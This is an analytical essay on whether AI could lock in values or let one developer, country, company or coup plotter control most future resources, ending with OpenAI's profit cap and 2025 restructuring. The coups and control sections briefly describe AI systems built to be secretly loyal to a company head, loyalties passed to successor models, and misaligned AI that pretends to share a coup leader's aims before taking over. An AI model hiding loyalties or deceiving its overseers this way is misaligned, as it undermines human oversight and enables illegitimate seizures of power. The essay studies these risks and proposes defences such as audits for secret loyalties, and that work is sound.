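- AI systems could enforce a constitution in one country or around the world. They could also enforce a treaty between countries, so this mechanism doesn't depend on a world government.
- Rulers could live indefinitely, either biologically or as digital copies. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
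- People could design the beings that come after them. A dictator whose subjects were made to approve of him would have no need to spy on them.
- People could alter their own minds, so that a zealot could make his faith immune to evidence.

Three further developments would each remove something that has upset such plans in the past. Once people had invented nearly everything that can be invented, new technology would stop overturning the social order. If one country or group held most of the power in the world, no competitor would force it to change. And if defence became much easier than attack, even a weak power could keep what it had.

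If defence is so easy that settled star systems are almost impossible to conquer, whoever reaches a star first can keep it, or sell it, for as long as it is useful. An auction of stars would favour whoever was richest at the time. The allocation of stars in the first few decades would shape who owned what billions of years later, even if nobody intended it to.

Rulers would not need the technology for permanent control at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can hold power for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The outcome depends on how fast the risk of losing power falls. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the government will certainly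 fall eventually, but because the periods keep doubling, it still has about a 12% chance of lasting ten million years.

MacAskill thinks this could matter within the lifetimes of people alive today because AGI will probably arrive this century. He cites forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus that put the chance at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. He also thinks advanced AI would more likely than not speed up technological progress enormously, which could turn one country or alliance's small lead into dominance. Leaders would have good reasons to tighten their grip on power during this upheaval, such as preventing someone from building a bioweapon, and longer lives would give them a selfish reason to keep it.

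He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how far apart the possible outcomes are, will fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall will come from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is his own judgement, not calculated from the seven mechanisms. It also assumes that people living now are in an unusually influential position, which some philosophers consider improbable from the outset.

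### Whether the goals would hold

The weakest point in the argument is that AI systems may not keep the goals people give them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that if nobody solves alignment, the likely result is a world run by misaligned AI, not a return to normal human politics. This is a good defence of the claim that AI would influence the long-run future, because AI would still have decided who ran it, but a weaker defence of lock-in. If people cannot build an AI that keeps its goals, the AI might not be able to build successors that keep its goals either, and its civilisation could drift as much as ours has.

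The proposed safeguards also work best against random errors. Error correction preserves any mistake in the original along with everything else, and a thousand identical copies would share the same blind spot, so a majority vote among them would not correct it. Briefing the copies differently, as proposed, would catch some of these cases. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman name computer security as their main uncertainty about outside threats, since a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is highly centralised.

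Tarsney's model shows how hard it is to make an effect last. If an effect can end in several independent ways, their yearly rates add up, so every cause has to become rare, including any that nobody has thought of. An institution might reduce its yearly risks from natural disasters and from rebellion to one in a billion each. If its AI systems still had a one-in-ten-thousand chance each year of changing their goals, the institution would last only about 10,000 years on average.

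Distance causes another difficulty. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across, so a settlement on the far side would wait up to 200,000 years for a reply to a question. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that a founding institution doesn't have to supervise its settlements if it sends each of them the same stable values and agreed procedures for resolving differences if they meet again. But they also recommend a central authority to interpret complicated goals, and light-speed delay rules that out across a galaxy. Distant settlements would have to rely on their own copies to notice if anything had gone wrong. An institution that stayed within a few neighbouring star systems would avoid most of this problem, but would control only a tiny part of what it could have reached.

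However, expansion could itself lock in a divided civilisation, without any one set of values becoming dominant. If many independent groups set out in different directions, they might never again be able to act together.

### What history can show

Past attempts at permanence have failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman attribute such failures to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technology and internal rebellion. They argue that each of these causes could disappear. For example, a world government would have no foreign enemies, and an AI army aligned with the regime would not join a coup. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably but eventually settles in one slot.

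These replies show that past failures don't rule out lock-in, but not that removing the known causes of those failures would be enough to achieve it. An analysis they cite, by Anders Sandberg, suggests that single causes matter less than one might think. It found that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so immortality would do little for a ruler who hadn't also dealt with coups, wars and uprisings.

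The historical record is too short to demonstrate the very low failure rates that lock-in requires, even for an institution that has never failed. After n years without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident only that the yearly failure rate is below about 3/n. A thousand years without a failure therefore rules out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. Establishing a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion years of observation, and 200 states observed for 5,000 years each would supply only one million years. The case for such low rates therefore has to rest on reasoning about how the lock-in machinery would work, without the test flights that engineers can use to check a new aircraft.

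The historical record is better evidence about motives. MacAskill points to the Albigensian Crusade, in which Pope Innocent III set out to destroy the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and to the purges of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot. Many rulers have tried to make their beliefs permanent by killing those who disagreed, and some largely succeeded. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Some future rulers would probably use better tools if they had them.

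MacAskill also suggests that the founders of the United States may have had an extremely lasting influence. Their constitution has preserved recognisably liberal values for more than two centuries, and if the country led the development of superintelligence, AI systems might enforce those values from then on. The example is selective, since people remember the constitutions that survived. Even if the founders did shape the next million years, they could not have foreseen it, because their influence would depend on a technology none of them could have imagined.

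Tarsney considers this lack of foresight a more serious problem than a lack of power. Somebody who knew the exact odds of every consequence could almost certainly find a way to improve the far future, even if only by writing a sufficiently persuasive book. Real people have to guess, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of expert political predictions fell towards chance about five years out. Tarsney knows of no body of forecasts that extends more than a century ahead. Lock-in would make some predictions easier, because a locked-in institution is more predictable than a changing one. But the people who decide what to lock in would still have to judge in advance whether it was worth keeping.

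## How one developer could come to control most future resources

If AI lets someone lock in the course of the far future, it matters who that is. Nobody is close to controlling most of the Earth's resources now, let alone those beyond it. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%.

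For the capture claim to come true, a developer starting from less than 1% would have to get through at least five steps.

| Step | What has to happen | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| A lead in AI | One developer's systems become clearly better than anyone else's | Rivals reach the same point at almost the same time |
| Feedback | AI speeds up AI research or the building of machines, so the lead widens | Ideas get harder to find, or chips, power and factories can't keep up |
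| An advantage over everyone | The leader gains more economic or military power than all its rivals together | Copying, theft, trade among the rivals, or a government that steps in |
| Control of resources on Earth, then in space | The leader reaches new energy and materials first | Rivals expand in proportion to their size |
| Lasting ownership | Nobody takes the resources back | Conquest, taxation, revolt, or a split among the owners |

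To illustrate with invented figures, if each of the five steps had a 50% chance of happening once the previous one had happened, the whole chain would have about a 3% chance. At 80% per step, it would have about a 33% chance. A very large early lead would make all the later steps more likely, so most of the dispute is about how large a lead can get.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace summarises the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another of the reading-group guides to the book. Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are enough for it to dominate the world completely. Whether any project gets one depends on how far the leader is ahead of the next project when AI begins to improve very fast.

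In the historical cases he looked at, leading projects were between a few months and a few years ahead of the runner-up. If AI takes decades to go from human level to far beyond it, a gap of a few months hardly matters. If it takes weeks, the leader could finish the transition before the runner-up starts it. Even a runner-up that had already started could be far behind when the leader finished, because progress would be fastest at the end.

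Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives three reasons to expect the gap to widen: training costs are rising, so fewer organisations can compete; AI that automates AI research would help whoever has it first; and governments may merge rival projects for security. A leader could then use its temporary advantage to buy up chips, sabotage competitors, or lobby for rules that hurt them. But Hadshar points out that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster, might never happen or might fizzle out quickly, and then the laggards would catch up.

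Bostrom's second term is "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. In Bostrom (2005), *What is a Singleton?*, this agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic whose citizens shared everything equally, so it doesn't have to involve capture. Bostrom suggests that people could set one up in advance to stop a state or an individual from using superintelligence to appropriate enormous resources.

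An actor with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to conquer the world with them. Bostrom thought that a superintelligent AI would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage to form a singleton.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, contributed a dissenting view to Grace's guide. He argued that new technologies usually spread because they are worth more when more people use them, so a small group will normally sell or lease what it has. If the group keeps its technology to itself, the rest of the world will still do more research than the group can. He calculated that a team with a $1 billion budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely.

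Such a jump would make the team's work worth about $10 trillion a year, which Christiano admitted was only a modest fraction of world output. AI budgets have grown since then, so a firm would now need a smaller jump to reach $10 trillion. SpaceX's AI business invested $12.7 billion in 2025, and a firm starting from that amount would need a jump of about 800-fold, which is still far more than any technology has given one firm.

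A reader objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can defeat the world's armies, or steal faster than others produce. Christiano replied that governments were much more likely to use force to confiscate a dominant firm's assets. But he accepted that a very fast jump in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.

### What a four-month lead is worth

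The value of a lead depends on how fast the economy grows while it lasts. Imagine two developers, A and B, who are equal except that A is four months ahead. B's output follows exactly the same path as A's, four months later. At any moment, then, A produces G times as much as B, where G is the factor by which A's output has grown over the past four months. A's share of their combined output is

share = G ÷ (1 + G)

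All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Output doubles every | Growth in four months (G) | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 1.26 | 56% |
| Month | 16 | 94% |
| Week | about 170,000 | 99.9994% |

If growth is steady, A's share stays the same however long growth continues. If both economies double every year, A will still have 56% when both are a million times larger.

If growth keeps accelerating, however, A's share of the total rises. The simplest model is hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to output and output would become infinite on a finite date. Then G = 1 + 4/m, where m is the number of months until A reaches that date. A has 52% of the total four years before that date, 67% four months before, 95% a week before, and 99% a day before.

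Real output can't become infinite, so growth has to level off. If it levels off at one doubling a month, A's share settles at 94%, as in the table. If growth later stops altogether, G falls to 1 and B catches up. So even an enormous temporary lead becomes permanent dominance only if A uses it to take something that B can't get later.

The calculation also assumes that B never shortens A's lead. If B copies A's discoveries and cuts the delay from four months to one, A's share under monthly doubling drops from 94% to 67%. The claim that one developer could control most future resources therefore depends on how fast growth becomes and on whether the lead survives imitation, theft, trade and force.

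### Whether a country could outgrow everyone else

Tom Davidson tests most of these conditions in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He leaves out war and asks whether a country could gain a decisive advantage through economic growth alone. He expects growth to accelerate because AGI and robots would let a country turn output directly into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

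Davidson's model is hyperbolic. If a country starts with output Y₀, its output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where k is a constant that is the same for every country. Bigger countries grow faster. Suppose one country starts with an output of $60 trillion and the rest of the world with $40 trillion (invented figures). By the time the leader reaches $600 trillion, the others have reached $100 trillion, and the leader's share has gone from 60% to 86%. When it reaches $6,000 trillion the others are at about $118 trillion, and its share is 98%.

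The United States produces about 25% of world output. If the countries producing the other 75% traded freely with each other, they would form the larger economy and outgrow it. Under this model, the leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks the US could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the US to about 70%. A 25% share cannot rise eightfold, but the estimate works if the ratio of American to foreign output does, going from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives the US 73%.

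The comparison overstates the US's prospects, because an eightfold rise is easier from a small base and Britain never came close to producing half of the world's output. A group of countries could meet the condition more easily. The US and its allies already produce more than half.

No country is self-sufficient, however. Before the US could produce leading chips alone, it would have to reinvent the most advanced chipmaking machines, which come from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with 60% of the total would still have 60%, and at very high growth rates it might recover within weeks. But the leader keeps its share only if the damage is about equal. If its $60 trillion fell to a third and the others' $40 trillion only to half, both would have $20 trillion and the leader would lose its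 majority. Davidson considers it more plausible that countries would separate gradually, or agree to a trade deal that lets the leader stay ahead.

He takes technological diffusion much more seriously. Lagging countries can copy discoveries the leader had to make from scratch, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. In AI, the mere announcement of OpenAI's o1, with a graph showing that it did better with more computing time to answer, made it much easier for others to build similar systems. Rivals can also train their own models on the answers of a model they pay to use, and they can buy a robot and take it apart.

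Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the US. Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to sell their systems' labour to foreign manufacturers. In Germany, for example, manufacturers' staff would follow the AI's instructions to build better robots, which would then build more robots there. If several AI companies were competing for the work, German firms might keep most of the gains.

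To prevent this, the US government would have to ban many profitable sales, making its own citizens and its allies poorer. Davidson thinks a group that had seized power or a bloc of allies trying to outgrow authoritarian countries might do it. Secrets might also be easier to keep once AI systems did all the research, since rivals would have no employees to bribe or hire. But a thief would need only one set of model files to get the equivalent of the entire research staff.

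Davidson's last objection is that one split sets a precedent for another. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. Members of a bloc might refuse to start for fear of being left behind next. But he thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of its economy from splitting off.

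He tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion. The calculation also leaves out the most obvious reaction of a country that expects to become irrelevant soon, which is to attack while it still can.

### Whether a company could do it

Davidson also considers whether a single company could come to control most future resources, which he calls unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which would give it nearly all the world's quality-adjusted cognitive labour. It would then have to acquire more physical capital (factories, machines, robots) than everyone else combined before a competitor caught up.

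The rest of the world has productive capital worth about $400 trillion, far more than the company could buy. In Davidson's toy model, the company acquires $1 trillion worth and has nine months to make it reproduce itself. If this capital doubles every month, it grows by a factor of 2⁹ = 512, to $512 trillion, which is more than the rest of the world has.

Davidson estimates that the doubling time just after AGI is about a year. At that rate, the company has $1.7 trillion after nine months, which is less than half a percent of what everyone else has. It would need more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. Davidson later added that he should have assumed more capable AI, after a period of very fast software improvement, and that this makes a short enough doubling time more plausible. Even so, somebody would have to build the factories in view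 of a government with strong national security reasons to intervene.

### Taking power without earning it

Seizing a government that already controls a large part of the world is faster than outgrowing the world. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group, or even one person, might do this in an established democracy. Today a coup needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and their ability to refuse is one of the main protections against dictatorship. AI could remove this protection in three ways.

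Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. A president who is commander-in-chief could plausibly argue that military robots should follow his orders, and the builders might never settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal. Or the head of an AI company could have systems built to be secretly loyal to him. If those systems helped develop their successors, they could pass the loyalty on through each generation until an army bought systems that had it. Finally, a few insiders might have sole access to AI that was superhuman at hacking, strategy or weapons design, and use it to take over other people's military systems or build their own.

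Forethought estimates that by 2030 a leading project could run 1 to 10 billion AI workers, each working about five times as many hours as a person. That would be equivalent to 5 to 50 billion human workers, compared with a world population of about eight billion. The estimate assumes that AI will by then use computation as efficiently as a human brain does, and Forethought doesn't claim to know that it will.

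A coup may need much less than that. A few battalions have been enough when the plotters could persuade the rest of the army to stay out. Under the proposed defences, armies would buy AI from several independent suppliers, no single person would command enough military AI to stage a coup, outside auditors would check AI systems for secret loyalties, and laboratories would share their best capabilities with several institutions. Forethought thinks such measures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early, though a leader moving to seize power could remove some of them.

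A successful coup would still give its leaders control of only one country. Hadshar points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government. Anyone who seized the American government would still have to deal with China, and would again face Davidson's problem of how to outgrow or overpower the rest of the world.

### Who would actually be in control

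"One developer" could mean four different things, and the difference matters to everybody else.

If the firm is in control, its shareholders, directors and managers share power under some country's laws. That country's courts can enforce the firm's contracts or break it up, and its government can tax it. The firm could make enormous profits without having any say in how that government uses its army.

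If the head of the firm is in control, the checks inside the firm no longer work. Musk's 82.4% of the votes at SpaceX would let him outvote the other shareholders, but he would still need thousands of people to do what he asks. An AI workforce loyal to him would remove that need. In Grace's summary, Bostrom makes a related distinction between the size of the group that works on a project and the size of the group that controls it.

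A state could use its police and army to take control from either of them, and the firm's data centres are on some state's territory. A government that expected the firm to become more powerful than itself would have a strong reason to nationalise it, and could do so without understanding the technology. Secrecy might protect a small project for a while, but probably not one that uses as much electricity as a city. Hadshar warns, though, that if AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, the government might start serving them instead of its citizens. And even if a state did nationalise the firm, power would still be concentrated, in a president or a ministry.

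The AI system itself might end up in control if nobody has solved alignment. A person could stage a coup with AI that only pretended to share his aims, and Forethought thinks he might rule until the AI took over. The AI would then control the resources instead of its developer. This risk is also a deterrent, since anyone planning a coup has to worry that his own AI will turn on him.

### From Earth to the Sun

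A lead on Earth fades once growth stops, so the next step in the argument is that the leader claims resources in space that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson argues that if a country produced 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system while it was ahead, it would keep its lead after everyone else had caught up in technology.

It is much less clear whether a claimant could get a larger share of space resources than its share of world output. A country with 60% of the world economy might get 60% of the new resources, which would preserve the existing inequality without increasing it. Other countries would also have good reason to object if it tried to take everything. Davidson leaves open whether the first to expand into space would take all of the resources there.

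*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the first firm to start building in space could come to control most future resources. In its scenario, a firm builds a Dyson swarm much as in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, but mines asteroids instead of Mercury. The post estimates that the swarm's collecting area would grow about 80-fold in four years. If the first firm had invested $500 million, a second firm that began four years later would need $40 billion to match it.

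By the share formula, the first firm ends up with about 99% of the combined total if it grows 80-fold during a four-year lead. At the same average pace, a four-month lead gives it only 59%. One commenter on the post argued that even a one-year gap would be decisive, and that for this reason nobody who had the technology would wait a year.

A secret start would get around this. The collectors could be only millimetres thick, and the operation could pass for ordinary asteroid mining, but the post gives only about a 20% chance that anyone could keep it secret, and then not for long. Another commenter thought even that was unrealistic, because most of the necessary machinery doesn't exist and developing it quickly would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide. Data centres in orbit might be a more ordinary first step. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers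 in Space?* gives the cost of energy as the main argument for them, because solar panels in the right orbits get stronger and steadier sunlight than panels on Earth.

### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. The United States, Russia and China are all parties. The treaty also makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space, so a government can't evade it simply by sending a private firm.

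This means that planting a flag on Mars would not confer ownership, but it leaves a large gap. A 2015 US law lets American companies own what they extract from asteroids, and under the Artemis Accords, principles that the US has agreed with many partner countries, extraction is not in itself appropriation. A ban on owning an asteroid protects very little if a company may own all the metal it extracts. Japan and the US have already brought back asteroid samples, on the Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions, and treated them as their own with little protest. No one has objected to spacecraft collecting sunlight near the Sun either. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, every stage in building a Dyson swarm has a legal precedent.

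The treaty also depends on countries to enforce it. Any party may leave on a year's notice, and no court can compel a country that is stronger than all the others. While several powers are roughly equal, the treaty gives them an agreed reason to resist an attempt to seize resources, but an actor that already had a decisive strategic advantage could ignore it. Space law could therefore help prevent one actor from taking control at an early stage, but would do little to reverse that control later.

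### Whether the first to arrive could stay

Without a court to enforce ownership, a developer would have to defend the resources it claimed. Around the Sun, the first mover's position may be weaker than it looks, because a rival could build solar collectors closer in and shade the first mover's. According to the same post, this would probably start a race towards the Sun that ends where the equipment overheats, so the best design might beat the earliest one.

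For conflicts between stars, the post's guess is that the balance is about 1:5 in favour of defence, meaning a defender would need only a fifth of its star's power to hold off an attacker using all the power of a similar star. One reason is that an attacker 100 light-years away sees the target as it was a century ago. Its weapons take at least another century to arrive, and it must then wait 100 years more to learn whether they worked. Another reason is that the defender has energy and materials close at hand for repairs.

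However, this applies only after a star's owner has had time to fortify it, which would take about 20 years according to the post. A first mover would probably arrive only a few years before the second, and fights between newly arrived spacecraft would favour the attacker, so arriving first would do little to determine who controls the star.

The post estimates that about 70% of the chance to determine the long-term future lies in competition on Earth, about 30% in competition for the Sun's energy, and almost none in competition for the stars. These are subjective guesses too, but the order makes sense. Whoever controlled most of the Sun's output could stop others from leaving the solar system, whereas a race to the stars between several strong powers would probably have several winners.

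A developer could also lose control of its own settlers. If settlers can easily defend a star system against strangers, they can defend it just as easily against the company or government that sent the first ship. Bostrom does not count a world government as a singleton if there are independent colonies within its reach. To keep the galaxy, a developer would need settlers, human or artificial, who still obeyed it when it could no longer force them to.

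## OpenAI's profit cap and who captures the value of AI

A developer has to promise to share its resources before it wins if nobody can take them back afterward. OpenAI made such a promise in 2019, when it capped its investors' returns, and withdrew it in 2025.

### What Altman said, and when

*Not for Private Gain* dates Altman's light-cone remark to 2020, which is almost certainly a mistake. The letter's footnote cites a video, dated 18 May 2019, of his interview with the journalist Connie Loizos at an event for her venture capital newsletter, StrictlyVC.

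The technology journalist Brian Merchant describes the same event in a report for the AI Now Institute. When Loizos asked how OpenAI planned to earn money, Altman said "we have no idea". The company had never had any revenue, and it had made investors a "soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. When the audience laughed, Altman said they could laugh, but this was what he believed would happen.

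The earlier date puts the remark two months after OpenAI announced its profit cap, so Altman was defending a rule his company had just adopted. It also means he was worrying about who would own the future of the universe when he couldn't say how OpenAI would earn any revenue. The two positions are consistent if he expected AGI to come before profits, as he apparently did.

### How the cap worked

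OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Each investor in the subsidiary negotiated a cap in advance, set as a multiple of their investment, and any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) set the multiple at 100 for first-round investors and said it expected lower multiples in later rounds.

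Suppose an investor puts in an amount I, with a cap of m times that amount and a claim to a share s of the profits. If total profits over the years come to P, then

investor's payout = s × P or m × I, whichever is smaller

and the nonprofit gets the rest of s × P. In the invented example below, the investor puts in $10 million, has a cap of 100 times and has a claim to 1% of the profits. The most this investor can ever receive is $1 billion.

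| OpenAI's total profits | 1% of the profits | Investor keeps | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $200 million | $200 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 billion | $999 billion |

The cap has no effect in the first two rows, where OpenAI is merely a very successful company. In the last row, it reduces the investor's return by 99.9%. OpenAI put the cap in its investment contract because it expected an outcome like the last row. It wrote that if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff.

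OpenAI's earliest investors were closer to the profit cap than its size suggests. According to *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*, a post on the EA Forum, anyone who invested when OpenAI was worth $3 billion or less would have reached 100 times their money by the time it was worth $300 billion, as it was in 2025. The estimate ignores dilution by later investors, and it is based on OpenAI's valuation rather than profits paid out.

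The same post quotes a 2023 report in The Economist that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If so, a 100-fold cap would have become 619-fold after 10 years and 3,800-fold after 20, so it would have been weakest in the distant, enormously profitable future it was meant for.

The cap also dealt only with money, while other rules covered control of the technology. The nonprofit's board governed the company, and when investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a financial stake could vote. Altman told Congress in 2023 that AGI was "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, gave Microsoft no right to AGI. These rules mattered more to the light-cone claim than the cap did, because a nonprofit that governed AGI could give it away, hand it to a public body or decide not to sell it, which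 might leave no profits to cap.

The board had less power in practice than on paper. It fired Altman in November 2023, but pressure from investors and employees brought him back within five days. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* treats the episode as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments, despite its unusual structure.

### The reversal

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. The new company would run the business, and the nonprofit would hold shares in it and do charitable work in health, education and science. *Not for Private Gain*, a letter whose signatories included former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the restructuring.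 The letter compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes.

Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now ran a rival, sued to block the conversion. In February 2025 he also led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Why did Elon Musk just offer to buy control of OpenAI*, argued that the bid was likely meant to make a low payment to the nonprofit hard to defend. OpenAI had to pay the nonprofit a fair price for what it gave up, and the Financial Times had reported a figure of about $30 billion, far below Musk's offer. Buyers usually pay a premium of 20–30% to control a company, and sometimes as much as 70%. At the $300 billion valuation then under discussion, control of OpenAI would have been worth between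 $60 billion and $210 billion.

Altman turned the offer down. The judge in Musk's lawsuit called his claims a "stretch" but let parts of the case go to trial. The case was still open when OpenAI completed its restructuring that October.

By May 2025, after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI had agreed that the nonprofit would stay in control. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) judged that this took Altman only part of the way to his goal. OpenAI still planned to remove the profit cap. In a letter to employees, published by OpenAI (2025), Altman wrote that the capped structure had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did because there were now many good AGI companies. He also wrote that serving everyone would take hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually take trillions. According to Fortune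 (2025), he told reporters that more capital would make it easier to buy other firms and do "other normal things companies would do".

The argument from competition is weaker than it looks. If many companies share the market, OpenAI is less likely to earn enough for the caps to matter, so investors give up little by keeping them. The caps would cost investors most if OpenAI became dominant. *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that investors made their funding conditional on removing the cap, which suggests they took this possibility seriously.

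Altman's argument about fundraising is stronger. An investor who can buy ordinary shares in a rival will want some compensation for accepting a cap, even one that will probably never apply. In a court filing, OpenAI complained that all its significant competitors could offer ordinary shares to investors and staff. This competition explains why one company would find a cap hard to keep, but it doesn't show that the public is better off without one.

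### What the Foundation received

In September 2025, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, announced in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would be worth more than $100 billion. The restructuring took effect on 28 October. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the other 47%. All of them own ordinary shares with no cap on returns.

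The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price is more than ten times as high after 15 years. That would take average growth of about 16.6% a year. If the number of shares stayed the same, the company would then be worth over $5 trillion. OpenAI promises "significant additional equity" but hasn't disclosed how much. Like the old cap, the warrant gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI succeeds on a huge scale, but it doesn't cap investors' returns.

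The nonprofit's percentage share of OpenAI barely changed during a year of public argument. In October 2024, The Information reported that the nonprofit would get at least 25%, then worth $37.5 billion, according to *The Mask Comes Off*. The stake is worth more now mainly because OpenAI's valuation has risen.

The campaign achieved more on control. Before agreeing not to object, the attorneys general obtained 20 concessions, which Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) sets out. These are the most important:

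- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors.
- The company must adopt OpenAI's Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead.
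- OpenAI must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it changes the company's mission or control, and must meet them regularly.

Some of these are weaker than they sound. Shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Given the ownership at closing, reaching two-thirds without the Foundation would take about nine-tenths of the other shares. The promise to help a rival is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, so it may not be legally binding. The two boards are nearly identical, so directors who want the company to do well also have to police it. At first only one director sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and a second was due to join him within a year.

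The Foundation's current directors include Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who argued against Bostrom's scenario in which a small project outcompetes the world.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models now last until 2032 and include models built after AGI, while the Foundation lost its right to govern AGI. *Not for Private Gain* calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the first proposal, but expresses regret over the Foundation's loss and concern about its warrant, which gives it more shares if the share price rises tenfold in 15 years. The warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to prefer speed when the public might need caution.

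### How much the nonprofit gave up

In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion and thinks one could make a plausible case for over $500 billion. He leaves the full calculation to others, but cites an estimate by Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that the old caps allowed investors about $272 billion in total.

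The table uses that figure to compare the two arrangements, on the assumption that investors would have received the first $272 billion and the nonprofit everything after that. It leaves out the warrant.

| Total to divide | Nonprofit under the caps | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | nothing | $26 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
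| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $30.9 trillion | $30.6 trillion | $8 trillion |

The nonprofit is better off with ordinary shares only if OpenAI turns out to be worth less than about $368 billion. At the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, the nonprofit loses $98 billion, much less than Mowshowitz's figure.

But a valuation averages over good and bad outcomes, and the old arrangement paid the nonprofit only in the good ones. Suppose, with invented odds, that OpenAI has an even chance of being worth $1 trillion or nothing, so its average value is still $500 billion. Under the caps, the nonprofit could expect half of $728 billion, or $364 billion. With 26%, it can expect $130 billion, which is $234 billion less. The more OpenAI's value depends on a small chance of very large success, the more the nonprofit gave away. Mowshowitz believes that most of OpenAI's potential profit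 comes from futures where profits exceed $1 trillion, so a loss of around $250 billion follows fairly naturally from his view. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, he had argued that a fair deal would have left the nonprofit with over half of the shares.

The $500 billion figure is much harder to justify. Mowshowitz first thought OpenAI's valuation excluded the nonprofit's interest, then corrected himself. If the whole company was worth $500 billion and the nonprofit kept $130 billion, it can't have lost more than $370 billion. Anyone claiming a larger loss would have to value the company more highly or put a price on the control rights.

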